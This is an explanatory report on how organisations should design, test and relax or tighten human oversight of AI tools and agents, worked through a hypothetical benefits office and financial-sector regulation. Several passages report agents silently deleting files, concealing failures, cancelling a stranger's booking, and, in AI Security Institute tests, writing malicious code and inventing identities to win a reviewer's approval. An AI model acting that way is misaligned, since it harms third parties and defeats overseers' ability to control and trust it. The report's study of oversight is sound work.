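The total counts a small overpayment and a wrongful refusal equally. The table splits the example's errors into these two types and counts each wrongful refusal as 20 small payment errors, though both the split and the weight are invented.

| Errors per month | Pilot | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Small payment errors the tool makes | 70 | 240 |
| Small payment errors that get through | 18 | 114 |
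| Wrongful refusals the tool makes | 10 | 60 |
| Wrongful refusals that get through | 2 | 36 |
| All errors that get through | 20 | 150 |
| Weighted total | 58 | 834 |

After the expansion, 7.5 times as many errors get through, but the weighted harm is more than 14 times as high because caseworkers now miss most wrongful refusals.

The office could instead let awards go out automatically and have caseworkers examine every refusal thoroughly. If they caught 90% of wrongful refusals, six would get through, along with all 240 small payment errors. That is 246 errors instead of 150, but the weighted total falls from 834 to 360. Checking only refusals does less harm whenever a wrongful refusal is more than 4.2 times as bad as a small payment error, so the office doesn't have to agree on an exact weight.

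### Starting with approval of every output

Many organisations plan to have people approve every output at first and to relax this once the system has proved reliable. This is a sensible way to begin because approval protects people while the organisation knows least about the system, and the organisation can learn about the system's errors from each correction.

The energy-sector consultant described earlier recommended this plan in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, which reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. But the study as a whole warns against treating looser oversight as progress. Its researchers had previously published a maturity model with five levels of AI adoption. After the interviews, they replaced it with a "health check" covering eight dimensions, including the AI's authority, the methods for checking its work, human oversight, and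 whether staff will keep the skills to supervise it. Each dimension has five levels, and a higher level is not necessarily better.

The model's central claim is that the authority an organisation gives an AI system should fit the other dimensions that support it. The risk is too high if the system has more authority than the organisation can check, while elaborate checks on a system that can do very little create needless friction. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and the interviews did not test whether organisations with a better fit have fewer failures. The interviews were also mostly about software engineering, so applying the model to benefit claims takes some judgement.

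A good safety record may not justify looser oversight. One retail bank in the study requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. A defence architect said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. He also expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict, which suggests an organisation should record whether a limit on the system is legal or technical.

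The plan is also risky because objections can become rare when caseworkers stop checking. If an office responds by relaxing approval, it may give up a safeguard that it should have repaired.

### What evidence would justify relaxing approval?

The office might propose to stop approving each claim because the tool made no serious errors in 300 representative cases. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 serious errors a month if the office handles 10,000 claims a month.

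As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate after *n* cases with no errors is 3/*n*. The office would need about 3,000 error-free cases to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

The count must include errors that caseworkers corrected. If the tool made three serious errors in 300 claims and caseworkers caught them all, no claimant suffered, but removing approval would let serious errors through in about 1% of claims. Someone must therefore independently determine the right outcome for each claim, as in the second review described earlier.

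Before relaxing approval for a type of claim, the office should be able to show that:

- the upper limit on serious errors is acceptable at the new volume;
- the test cases resemble the claims it will receive, and come from the current version of the tool;
- reviewers catch enough seeded errors in their new role, such as watching automatic payments;
- it can find and correct the remaining errors before they do lasting harm;
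- it has the staff to return to full approval.

The office should also relax oversight for one type of claim at a time and have caseworkers keep approving a random share. If they still examined 5% of the 10,000 monthly claims carefully, the office would have 500 checked cases a month and 3,000 after six months. It would then learn, without waiting for complaints, whether the serious error rate had risen.

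An automated check can take over some of the work if it doesn't share the tool's faults. In the interview study, a telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write code and another to check it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. If the benefits tool misreads back payments, a second model from the same provider may misread them too.

#### When past cases don't represent the next stage

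A clean record is stronger evidence about the kinds of case that were common in it than about rare ones. If 15 of the 300 test claims came from self-employed people and none of those 15 had a serious error, the true error rate for such claims could still be as high as 18%. That might not matter much in a pilot with few such claims, but it would be a serious concern if the next stage covered a district where 40% of claimants were self-employed.

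Even 300 cases of the right type can mislead if they are too similar. Claims from one housing association may all use the same form, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests of whether the tool can read tenancy documents. Claimants and their advisers may also change what they submit once they learn how the tool works.

Giving a system more autonomy can make earlier evidence about it irrelevant. The energy-sector consultant recalled engineers who extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. This is one person's account of one incident, but it shows why the office can't rely on the tool's record of recommending payments to decide whether to let it make them.

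### When should oversight be tightened?

The office should require less evidence to tighten oversight than to relax it. Returning to full approval for two weeks takes staff time, while leaving a serious fault in place may cause people to lose their homes. A single serious error can justify requiring staff approval for every claim of that type until the office understands the cause. If the office finds one such error in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

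It also makes sense to tighten oversight before any error appears if the system gains new powers, its actions become harder to reverse, or an update introduces errors that are harder to see. A higher volume of cases can also justify it, because the office might have accepted two wrongful refusals a month in the pilot but not 36.

The office needs enough caseworkers for the tighter level of oversight. If it handles 10,000 claims a month over 20 working days, that is 500 a day. At ten minutes per approval, this would take 12.5 caseworkers working 400 minutes a day each. Five caseworkers would have only four minutes per claim and could end up rubber-stamping them. The office could require approval only for refusals, send fewer claims through the tool, or remove the tool's power to act until more staff are available.

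### Why AI agents are harder to oversee

An agent might handle a disability claim by reading the file, requesting documents, calculating income, updating the record and writing to the claimant. Suppose this takes 30 actions. If each action is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so about a quarter of claims would contain at least one wrong action. Many of these errors would be harmless, and the agent might correct some itself, but an early error can make all the later steps wrong.

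Having to approve each action would overwhelm reviewers. A caseworker with 120 claims a day would receive 3,600 requests, one every 6.7 seconds. That volume can cause the approval fatigue described earlier by Mitchell and colleagues and make a rule that looks strict ineffective.

Checking only the final letter can miss what the agent did along the way. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can silently edit or delete files, and that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. Testing beforehand can't cover every possible sequence of steps either, since agents are useful because nobody has to spell out those steps.

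Approving the agent's plan lies between these extremes. It takes less time and lets the reviewer see where a sequence of actions is heading. This matters because each action can look acceptable when the result is not, as in the OpenAI incidents. But an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The system therefore still needs to stop the agent if it tries something outside the approved plan.

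#### How approval habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise AI agents, including Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes the study as covering millions of interactions and reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

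Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. This increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces the main findings.

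These users were moving from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight. The rise in interruptions is mildly reassuring, since people who had stopped paying attention altogether would be unlikely to interrupt more. But interruptions could also rise because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to change anything, and because experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. The figures don't show what share of the agent's errors users caught. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, and Anthropic notes that some of the change may reflect users adjusting the default settings to their preferences.

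Approval rates, like override rates, can't show whether people were paying attention. Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post that also draws on Anthropic's data, gives 97% for requests to run a single command and contrasts this with how users responded to plans for a whole workflow. Most of the permission requests may have been harmless, so an organisation would have to plant harmful ones to find out whether users notice them.

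#### Which actions should wait for approval?

An organisation can reserve approval for actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. Singapore's IMDA, a government body that oversees the digital economy, takes a similar view of risk in its framework for agentic AI. It lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy among the factors that determine risk. In SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on agents in finance, the writer describes an Anthropic framework that sorts actions into always allowed, needs approval and blocked. The benefits office could apply it like this:

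| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claimant's file | Allowed | The agent needs it, and reading changes nothing |
| Draft a letter | Allowed | It has no effect until someone sends it |
| Send a refusal | Needs approval | The harm can be serious and quick |
| Change a claimant's bank details | Needs approval | Money sent to the wrong account may be unrecoverable |
| Delete original documents | Blocked | Nobody could check the decision later |

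Actions that look routine can be irreversible. The SC Media commentary describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't undo the cancellation. A rule requiring approval for "payments and deletions" might well not have covered that cancellation.

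Thresholds have gaps too. If payments above 500 need approval, an agent could make ten payments of 450 without asking anyone. The office should also limit the total an agent can pay to one account or in one day.

Approval must apply to what the agent does afterwards. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* recommends tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent can't alter the payment once someone has approved it. It also advises that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment.

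The reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, because a request written entirely by the agent is a poor basis for approval. SC Media reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the most serious, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Nobody was harmed, because this happened in a test.

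### Singapore's rules for banks and insurers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects financial institutions to match their controls to risk. It consulted on guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all forms of AI, and institutions should regularly review their controls, including human oversight, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The first expectations take effect on 7 October 2027 and the rest a year later. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* lists human control of AI systems among the later expectations.

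Under the final guidelines, institutions should consider how autonomous the system is and what could happen if it performs poorly. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal notes, The Straits Times reports.

The consultation draft gave more detail on how to assess risk. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), the media release for the draft, names three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes reliance as the degree of human involvement in the process the AI supports.

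Reliance can make an assessment circular. For example, a bank might rate a lending tool as low risk because a loan officer approves every decision, then use that rating to justify giving the officer less time. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that the draft asked institutions to assess both inherent and residual risk, which offers a way to avoid this. The bank should first rate the tool as if nobody were checking it, then subtract only the risk that its officers have been shown to remove. The draft also required human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue.

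#### A checkpoint before each action

MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether institutions need further guidance on agents. On 3 July 2026 it published a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Banks therefore don't have to follow it, but they must still meet the general guidelines.

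SAFR compares an agent's proposed action with a stored set of controls before the action is executed. According to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the check has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. For example, a payment within preset limits might go through automatically, while one to a new recipient might go to a person. An audit log records what happened.

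Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework is meant for agents that act by themselves, such as by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. The trials described in A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* covered more modest tasks, including routine payments within preset limits and document review, so they are weak evidence that the checks would work for a large credit decision.

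Under SAFR, people review only escalated actions, so its success depends on the escalation rules. A harmful action that those rules classify as routine takes effect before anyone sees it.

### Is it better to approve everything or only the riskiest actions?

People who favour limiting human approval point first to its cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, compared with 20–25% for the AI model's usage charges. Pan argues that the need for approval should depend on customer impact, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

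Pan's employer sells technology to companies that build such agents, so he has an interest in fewer approvals. The McKinsey figure gives only a share of the cost, so oversight could be three-quarters of a very small bill. It also doesn't measure how much harm the reviewers prevented. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene.

International guidance for banks has also moved towards selective approval. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report in June. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the non-binding draft recommended human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain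 thresholds. The final version calls for clear, risk-based triggers for approval, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. The final version also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

That last point is also the best argument for wide approval. If agents behave in ways nobody expects, a list of risky actions written in advance will be incomplete. The gym's managers, for example, would probably not have listed cancelling a stranger's booking.

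For a single output, review is worth its cost if:

Error rate × catch rate × harm prevented > cost of review

Suppose 3% of the benefits tool's refusals and 3% of its awards are wrong, and each review costs 10 in staff time. Caseworkers catch 90% of the wrongful refusals, each of which would do 2,000 worth of harm, so reviewing a refusal prevents 54 worth of harm on average. They catch 50% of the wrong awards, each of which would do 100 worth of harm, so reviewing an award prevents only 1.50. The office should review every refusal and a sample of the awards, unless the law requires more.

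Asking people to approve more of an agent's actions can make them less likely to catch each harmful one, so the office has to compare how many harmful actions get through under each arrangement. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 100 of them are harmful. If people review all 10,000 and catch 30% of the harmful ones, 70 get through. Rules could instead send 500 actions to people who have time to examine them and catch 80% of the harmful ones they see. If those 500 include 70 of the harmful actions, people stop 56 and 44 get through. If they include only 30, people stop 24 and 76 get through.

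Narrow approval therefore does better in this example only if the rules pick out more than 37.5% (30% divided by 80%) of the harmful actions. Wide approval would take 167 hours a month at one minute per action, while narrow approval would take 83 hours even at ten minutes per action. This saving doesn't show that the rules pick out the right actions.

The office can check the rules by examining a random sample of the actions that nobody approved, but a small sample can miss harmful ones. If 30 of those 9,500 actions are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 39% chance of containing none of them. The office would therefore need to sample every month and require approval for any harmful type of action it finds.

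## Who should do the reassessment, and what should follow if oversight fails it?

The benefits office could ask at least five kinds of assessor to examine its oversight. The most independent assessors tend to know the least about the work, so the office will usually need more than one kind.

| Assessor | Independence | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Low, since a bad result delays its own project | Full within the office | Knows the tool and procedures, but may share the reviewers' blind spots |
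| Internal audit | Moderate, if it reports to the board and not to the project's manager | Full within the office, little at the provider | Good at tracing records, often new to AI and benefit rules |
| Provider | Low, since it sells the tool | Full access to the model, little to the office | Knows the tool's errors best, and caseloads and office pressure least |
| Outside auditor | Higher, though the office usually chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Has seen other organisations, but must learn the local work |
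| Regulator | High | Can often compel answers, but seldom visits | Knows the law and the sector, with little time for one office |

The project team can prepare seeded claims and extract logs, but someone else should set the pass mark and decide whether the oversight met it. The FSB's June 2026 draft likewise recommended that staff who had no part in designing or developing an AI system should monitor it after launch.

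The provider has a conflict of interest beyond its interest in selling the system. Under the AI Act, it decides which oversight measures to build in and which the deployer must carry out, as a legal scholar explains in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues. If it also assessed the oversight, it would be judging its own design. It should still give the assessor a list of known errors and a history of updates.

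Outside auditors can be lenient towards clients who pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. A benefits office also has reason to prefer a lenient auditor, although testing caseworkers is very different from measuring smoke. A ministry with many benefits offices could assign the auditors itself and repeat a few of their tests.

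Regulators can compare organisations across a sector. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work done by AI, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). These meetings can draw attention to a problem, but they don't show whether reviewers at a particular bank catch errors.

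Many organisations in the EU also have a data protection officer, who monitors compliance and advises management independently. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, suggests that these officers could make sure the organisation sets quality requirements for its reviewers and checks them. She adds that the officers' value depends on how well they understand the technology.

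Internal audit is a reasonable choice to lead the reassessment in most offices. It could borrow an experienced caseworker from another office to judge the test claims. A small organisation without internal auditors could exchange assessors with a similar one nearby. An outside auditor is worth the expense after a serious incident, or when the findings might embarrass the managers internal audit reports to.

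### What reviewers and claimants can add

Caseworkers should not assess their own checking, but they can tell the assessor things that no log records, such as which fields they ignore and which unofficial shortcuts keep the queue moving. They can also suggest errors to seed, as long as the assessor uses those errors to test other caseworkers. The assessor should show them the draft findings, because a practice that looks careless may have a good explanation.

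Claimants know about harm that isn't recorded in the office's files. In a talk summarised in the seminar report, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami argued that formal audits often miss harms that users discover themselves, particularly harms to marginalised groups. She and her colleagues built WeAudit, a platform where users can investigate a system together. This approach works best when people can compare results. A benefits claimant usually sees only one decision, so the office would have to bring claimants together or collect their accounts itself.

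The office should also hear from people who don't appeal. It could interview 30 refused claimants chosen at random and ask whether the letter described their income correctly. If a tenth of refusals were wrong, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

People can't report a problem with an AI system if they don't know that the office uses one. Levitina warns that an organisation may avoid telling people about automation by treating its decisions as human ones. She proposes that organisations always disclose automation and explain how much a person contributed. The assessor could also check that explanation against claimants' accounts. For example, a claimant might report that a supposedly careful review missed a payslip they had sent.

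### Who gets the blame?

When a wrongful refusal is discovered, the easiest person to blame is the caseworker whose name is on it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system. The human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

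In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, applied the idea to two Boeing crashes. Many people first blamed the pilots, then learned that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. Laux said the pilots "had no chance", which may be too strong. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the system's design, maintenance and the crew's response.

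An operator can be partly at fault even when the organisation has made the failure likely. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety operator was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised both the operator and Uber, citing the company's risk assessment, supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one before the crash. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Punishing her may have been justified, but it did not help other bored operators stay alert.

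Sterz and colleagues connect control with responsibility, arguing that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have intentions that fit the role, according to the abstract in the seminar report. A caseworker who cannot see the payslip or stop the letter fails that test, however good their intentions. An office that knowingly leaves a caseworker in that position has little right to blame them for the result.

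In a root-cause analysis, the assessor works backwards from an error to the conditions that made it likely, rather than looking for a culprit. Suppose a caseworker approved a wrongful refusal in 40 seconds. The payslip would have exposed the mistake, but the schedule left too little time to open it. Managers had set that pace when the tool still interpreted back payments correctly. They did not revise it after an update changed that, because the provider had never announced the change and the contract did not require it to.

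The assessor should test each link in this chain. One way is to give the same claim to ten other caseworkers under the same conditions. If eight of them also approve the refusal, replacing the first caseworker would achieve little. If only one does, the assessor has reason to examine the first caseworker's skill or conduct.

This method can also go wrong when a failure has several causes, because the assessor may stop at a convenient one, especially if the next question would be about a senior manager's budget. The method also doesn't excuse everyone. A caseworker who had enough time and information but sold their password to a colleague has committed misconduct, and better software is not the main remedy.

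### Matching the remedy to the cause

Test results can show whether overseers failed because they lacked knowledge or because they lacked time, information or authority. The remedy depends on the cause and on who has the power to change it.

| Cause | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers don't recognise the tool's errors | Retrain them on the errors they miss, with feedback | The office, using the provider's list of known errors |
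| They have too little time | Give each caseworker fewer claims | The office, if it can pay for more staff or accept delays |
| The evidence is missing or hard to find | Improve the interface | Usually the provider, though the office may be able to open documents beside it |
| Their objections have no effect | Let them stop a decision themselves | The office's managers, unless the software blocks it |
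| They can't catch errors in one type of claim | Stop using the tool for that type | The office |
| Serious errors are getting through and nobody knows why | Pause the tool | The office, the provider if it hosts the tool, or an authority with the legal power |
| No affordable arrangement catches enough errors | Withdraw the tool | The office, or the provider for all its customers |

Organisations may be tempted to retrain staff whatever the cause of the failure, because retraining is cheap and requires no negotiation with the provider. If the caseworkers already knew how to find the answer but lacked the time, a course will not solve the problem and will take them away from a growing queue.

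A deployer often can't change the provider's model or screen. If the provider refuses to help, the office can hold refusal letters overnight, show the payslips in a separate window, or remove self-employed claimants from the tool. These measures make the errors easier to catch or less harmful, but the tool will keep making them. An office with many claims and a weak contract may eventually have to choose between paying for manual checks indefinitely and replacing the tool.

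The FSB's draft lists possible responses to poor performance, including closer monitoring, adjustments to the output, redevelopment and retirement. It also suggests more intensive human oversight or limiting the system to lower-risk uses, often as temporary measures while the institution deals with the underlying problem. More human oversight makes sense when the model has got worse and the reviewers are doing well, but asking reviewers to check more could make matters worse if they have just failed a reassessment.

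The office should give every temporary measure an end date and retest the caseworkers with new cases before lifting it. For example, if managers add payslips to the screen and the catch rate stays at 45%, they should reconsider the diagnosis before trying another improvement.

The office also has to correct the errors that got through before the reassessment. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of 2,400 daily claims, which is 24 errors a day, and the catch rate fell from 80% to 60% about 100 working days ago. Roughly 480 additional errors have reached claimants since then (24 × 0.2 × 100). Retraining does not correct those errors, and the office should not wait for claimants to appeal. It could search for refusals that involve the missed type of error, reopen them, and tell claimants if it finds a mistake.

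### Falling back on manual work

A pause is practical only if the organisation can manage without the AI system. In one case in the FSB's draft, a bank tested a machine-learning model and found substantial adverse outcomes. The model was also complex and harder to assess. The bank postponed any further deployment and kept using its existing non-AI model, which was easy because that model was still available.

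The benefits office would find this harder. Its 20 caseworkers can each decide 40 claims a day by hand, or 800 in total, while 2,400 arrive. A pause of ten working days would leave a backlog of 16,000 claims. Restarting the tool would not clear the backlog, because all the caseworkers would be busy with new claims.

The office may not have to stop everything. The FSB's draft describes "kill switches" that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. Suppose 30% of the tool's recommendations are refusals and the fault affects only those. The caseworkers could decide these 720 claims by hand in 7,200 of the 8,000 minutes available each day. That leaves time to check 80 awards thoroughly while the rest go out automatically. If the fault might affect awards too, the office would need a different plan, such as paying people provisionally and checking their claims later.

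The office should decide in advance which claims to handle first, so that someone facing eviction next week does not wait behind a person who wants to correct a spelling mistake. It also needs paper forms or a basic computer system that works without the tool, and a way to re-enter the results afterwards.

Caseworkers must still know how to decide a claim without the tool. An office could have each of them decide four claims a week unaided, which would take 40 minutes, or 2% of their working time. No study has established that this is enough, and the colonoscopy trials have conflicting results on whether experts lose skill at all. The office would have to test caseworkers without the tool to find out whether four claims are enough. It could also run a half-day exercise with the tool switched off, which would reveal practical problems that individual tests miss, such as an expired login to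 the old payments system.

### What the written record should contain

A useful record lets someone who was not there understand the result and challenge it. It should include:

- the version of the tool, the claims it handled, the oversight level and the caseload at the time;
- who carried out the reassessment, who paid them, and any conflict of interest;
- the pass mark, and the date on which the office set it;
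- the number and type of test cases, the catch and false-alarm rates, and the uncertainty around them;
- the suspected causes, with the evidence for and against each one;
- the decision, who made it, and any disagreement;
- each remedy, the person responsible, the deadline and the result of the retest;
- what the office did for people already harmed.

The date of the pass mark matters because an office that already knows its caseworkers caught 68% of errors may set the mark at 65% so that they pass. Recording disagreement protects an assessor whose warning managers reject, and helps later investigators distinguish a caseworker's mistake from a risk that management accepted.

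Levitina recommends that organisations' data protection impact assessments include the requirements for reviewers and a review of their performance. This would show the weaknesses to the people who approve the system. The office should keep individual test scores out of widely circulated documents, because caseworkers who fear exposure have more reason to hide mistakes.

### Should the office be trying to repair its oversight at all?

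The remedies so far assume that good enough oversight is possible. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the review of 41 policies mentioned earlier. He concludes that people cannot do what these policies require, based on research into how people use algorithmic advice. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they can introduce their own errors and biases when they override the algorithm.

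Green also objects that ineffective oversight can make a bad system more acceptable. If an office promises that a caseworker checks every refusal, ministers may approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected. The promise also shifts responsibility from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. In the Oxford podcast, Laux says studies have found that people tend to trust an AI system more when told there is a human in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. The finding supports part of Green's argument, but it doesn't show how often such promises lead governments to adopt tools they would otherwise reject.

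He therefore wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed human oversight would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Under this proposal, the benefits office could not launch a tool with known faults simply by adding a caseworker's signature.

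Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their conditions for effectiveness, described earlier, imply that oversight fails for identifiable reasons and that organisations can improve it through technical design, the choice and preparation of overseers, and working conditions. If so, the failure of most existing arrangements does not prove that every arrangement must fail. But their paper is a conceptual analysis, and Green could reasonably accept the conditions while doubting that a busy benefits office will ever meet them.

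In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux plans for individual overseers to fail by adapting principles that democracies use to limit the damage officials can do. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and share decisions with others. Institutions should have limited powers, and their work should be transparent and open to challenge in court. In the benefits office, a caseworker's authority to review claims might expire after a year unless a reassessment renewed it, and a panel might decide the hardest refusals.

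But extra institutions can fail in the same ways as individuals. A panel may be rushed, and people who have worked together for years may miss the same errors. Laux says in the podcast that proper evaluation would mean testing whether overseers follow their instructions, which is slower and more expensive than completing a checklist.

These positions are closer than they first appear. Sterz and colleagues describe what the office would have to show, Laux adds checks in case the office is wrong, and Green says the office should have to make its case before launch. The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that some of the evidence comes only from use. An office can test caseworkers on past claims before launch, but it can't observe in advance how a year of boredom will affect them. It could seek approval for a small pilot first, then separate approval for full use. Reassessment would still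 be necessary afterwards as conditions changed.

### What experiments say about human oversight

The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues mentioned earlier, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports Green's doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), participants who worked in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy received recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops.

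Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. Decisions made with the fair system were less gender-biased, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

In the experiment, changing the AI system reduced bias, but adding a professional to check it did not. This suggests that a deployer who finds discrimination in its own results should press the provider to fix the system, and stop using it for those decisions in the meantime if the harm is serious. The experiment used simulated decisions and did not test people who had received months of feedback, so it does not show that oversight can never reduce discrimination.

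Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

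The average includes both gains and losses. Working together improved on both people and AI alone when people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than leaving the AI alone. Combining them also reduced performance on decision-making tasks, while the results for creating content were more promising. An office should therefore measure the tool and the caseworkers separately for each type of claim. If the tool is already more accurate at calculating rent, frequent overrides may do harm.

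This evidence predates current models, and more capable AI probably makes the unfavourable case more common. It also measures general performance, while oversight is meant to prevent particular harms. Suppose the benefits tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, including 20 wrongful refusals. Caseworkers correct 15 of the refusals and 15 smaller errors, but introduce 60 new small errors. The total rises to 130, so the combination is less accurate than the tool alone. But wrongful refusals fall from 20 to five. An office that cares most about wrongful refusals would be right to keep the caseworkers, though it should also try to reduce the new errors.

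Newer studies have mixed results. In Benk and Miller's experiment, described earlier, AI recommendations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported a better result in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, from a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women. AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. This found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and required 44% fewer readings. The trial did not include AI working alone, so it can't show whether the combination was better than AI by itself. But it does show that people and AI can work well together when an organisation decides carefully which cases need human attention.

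### Doubts among financial officials

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports a warning from officials that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. It reports that financial institutions should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before they introduced the technology. The subheading attributes this emphasis on overall accountability to executives at the Bank of England and the FSB. An earlier version names IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB, so the attribution to the FSB may be wrong.

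Firms have expressed similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) describes the rise of agentic AI as a challenge to the concept of a human in the loop. Several participants also thought traditional methods of validating models would become unsustainable as these systems spread. They may well be right, although financial firms also have a commercial interest in cheaper checks.

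The FSB still supports human oversight. Its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, says that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses of agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The officials' remarks to a journalist are not policy, but they are compatible with this guidance, because a person can approve the riskiest actions while a senior manager answers for the whole process, including whether that person has enough time.

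The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA set this out in October and confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Unlike a caseworker, a senior manager can usually reduce the caseload, renegotiate the contract or stop using the tool. Making senior managers responsible therefore means the blame is more likely to reach someone who can act on it, although it does not itself catch errors.

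Human checks remain common in the meantime. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published the same month, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These firms are not representative of the whole sector.

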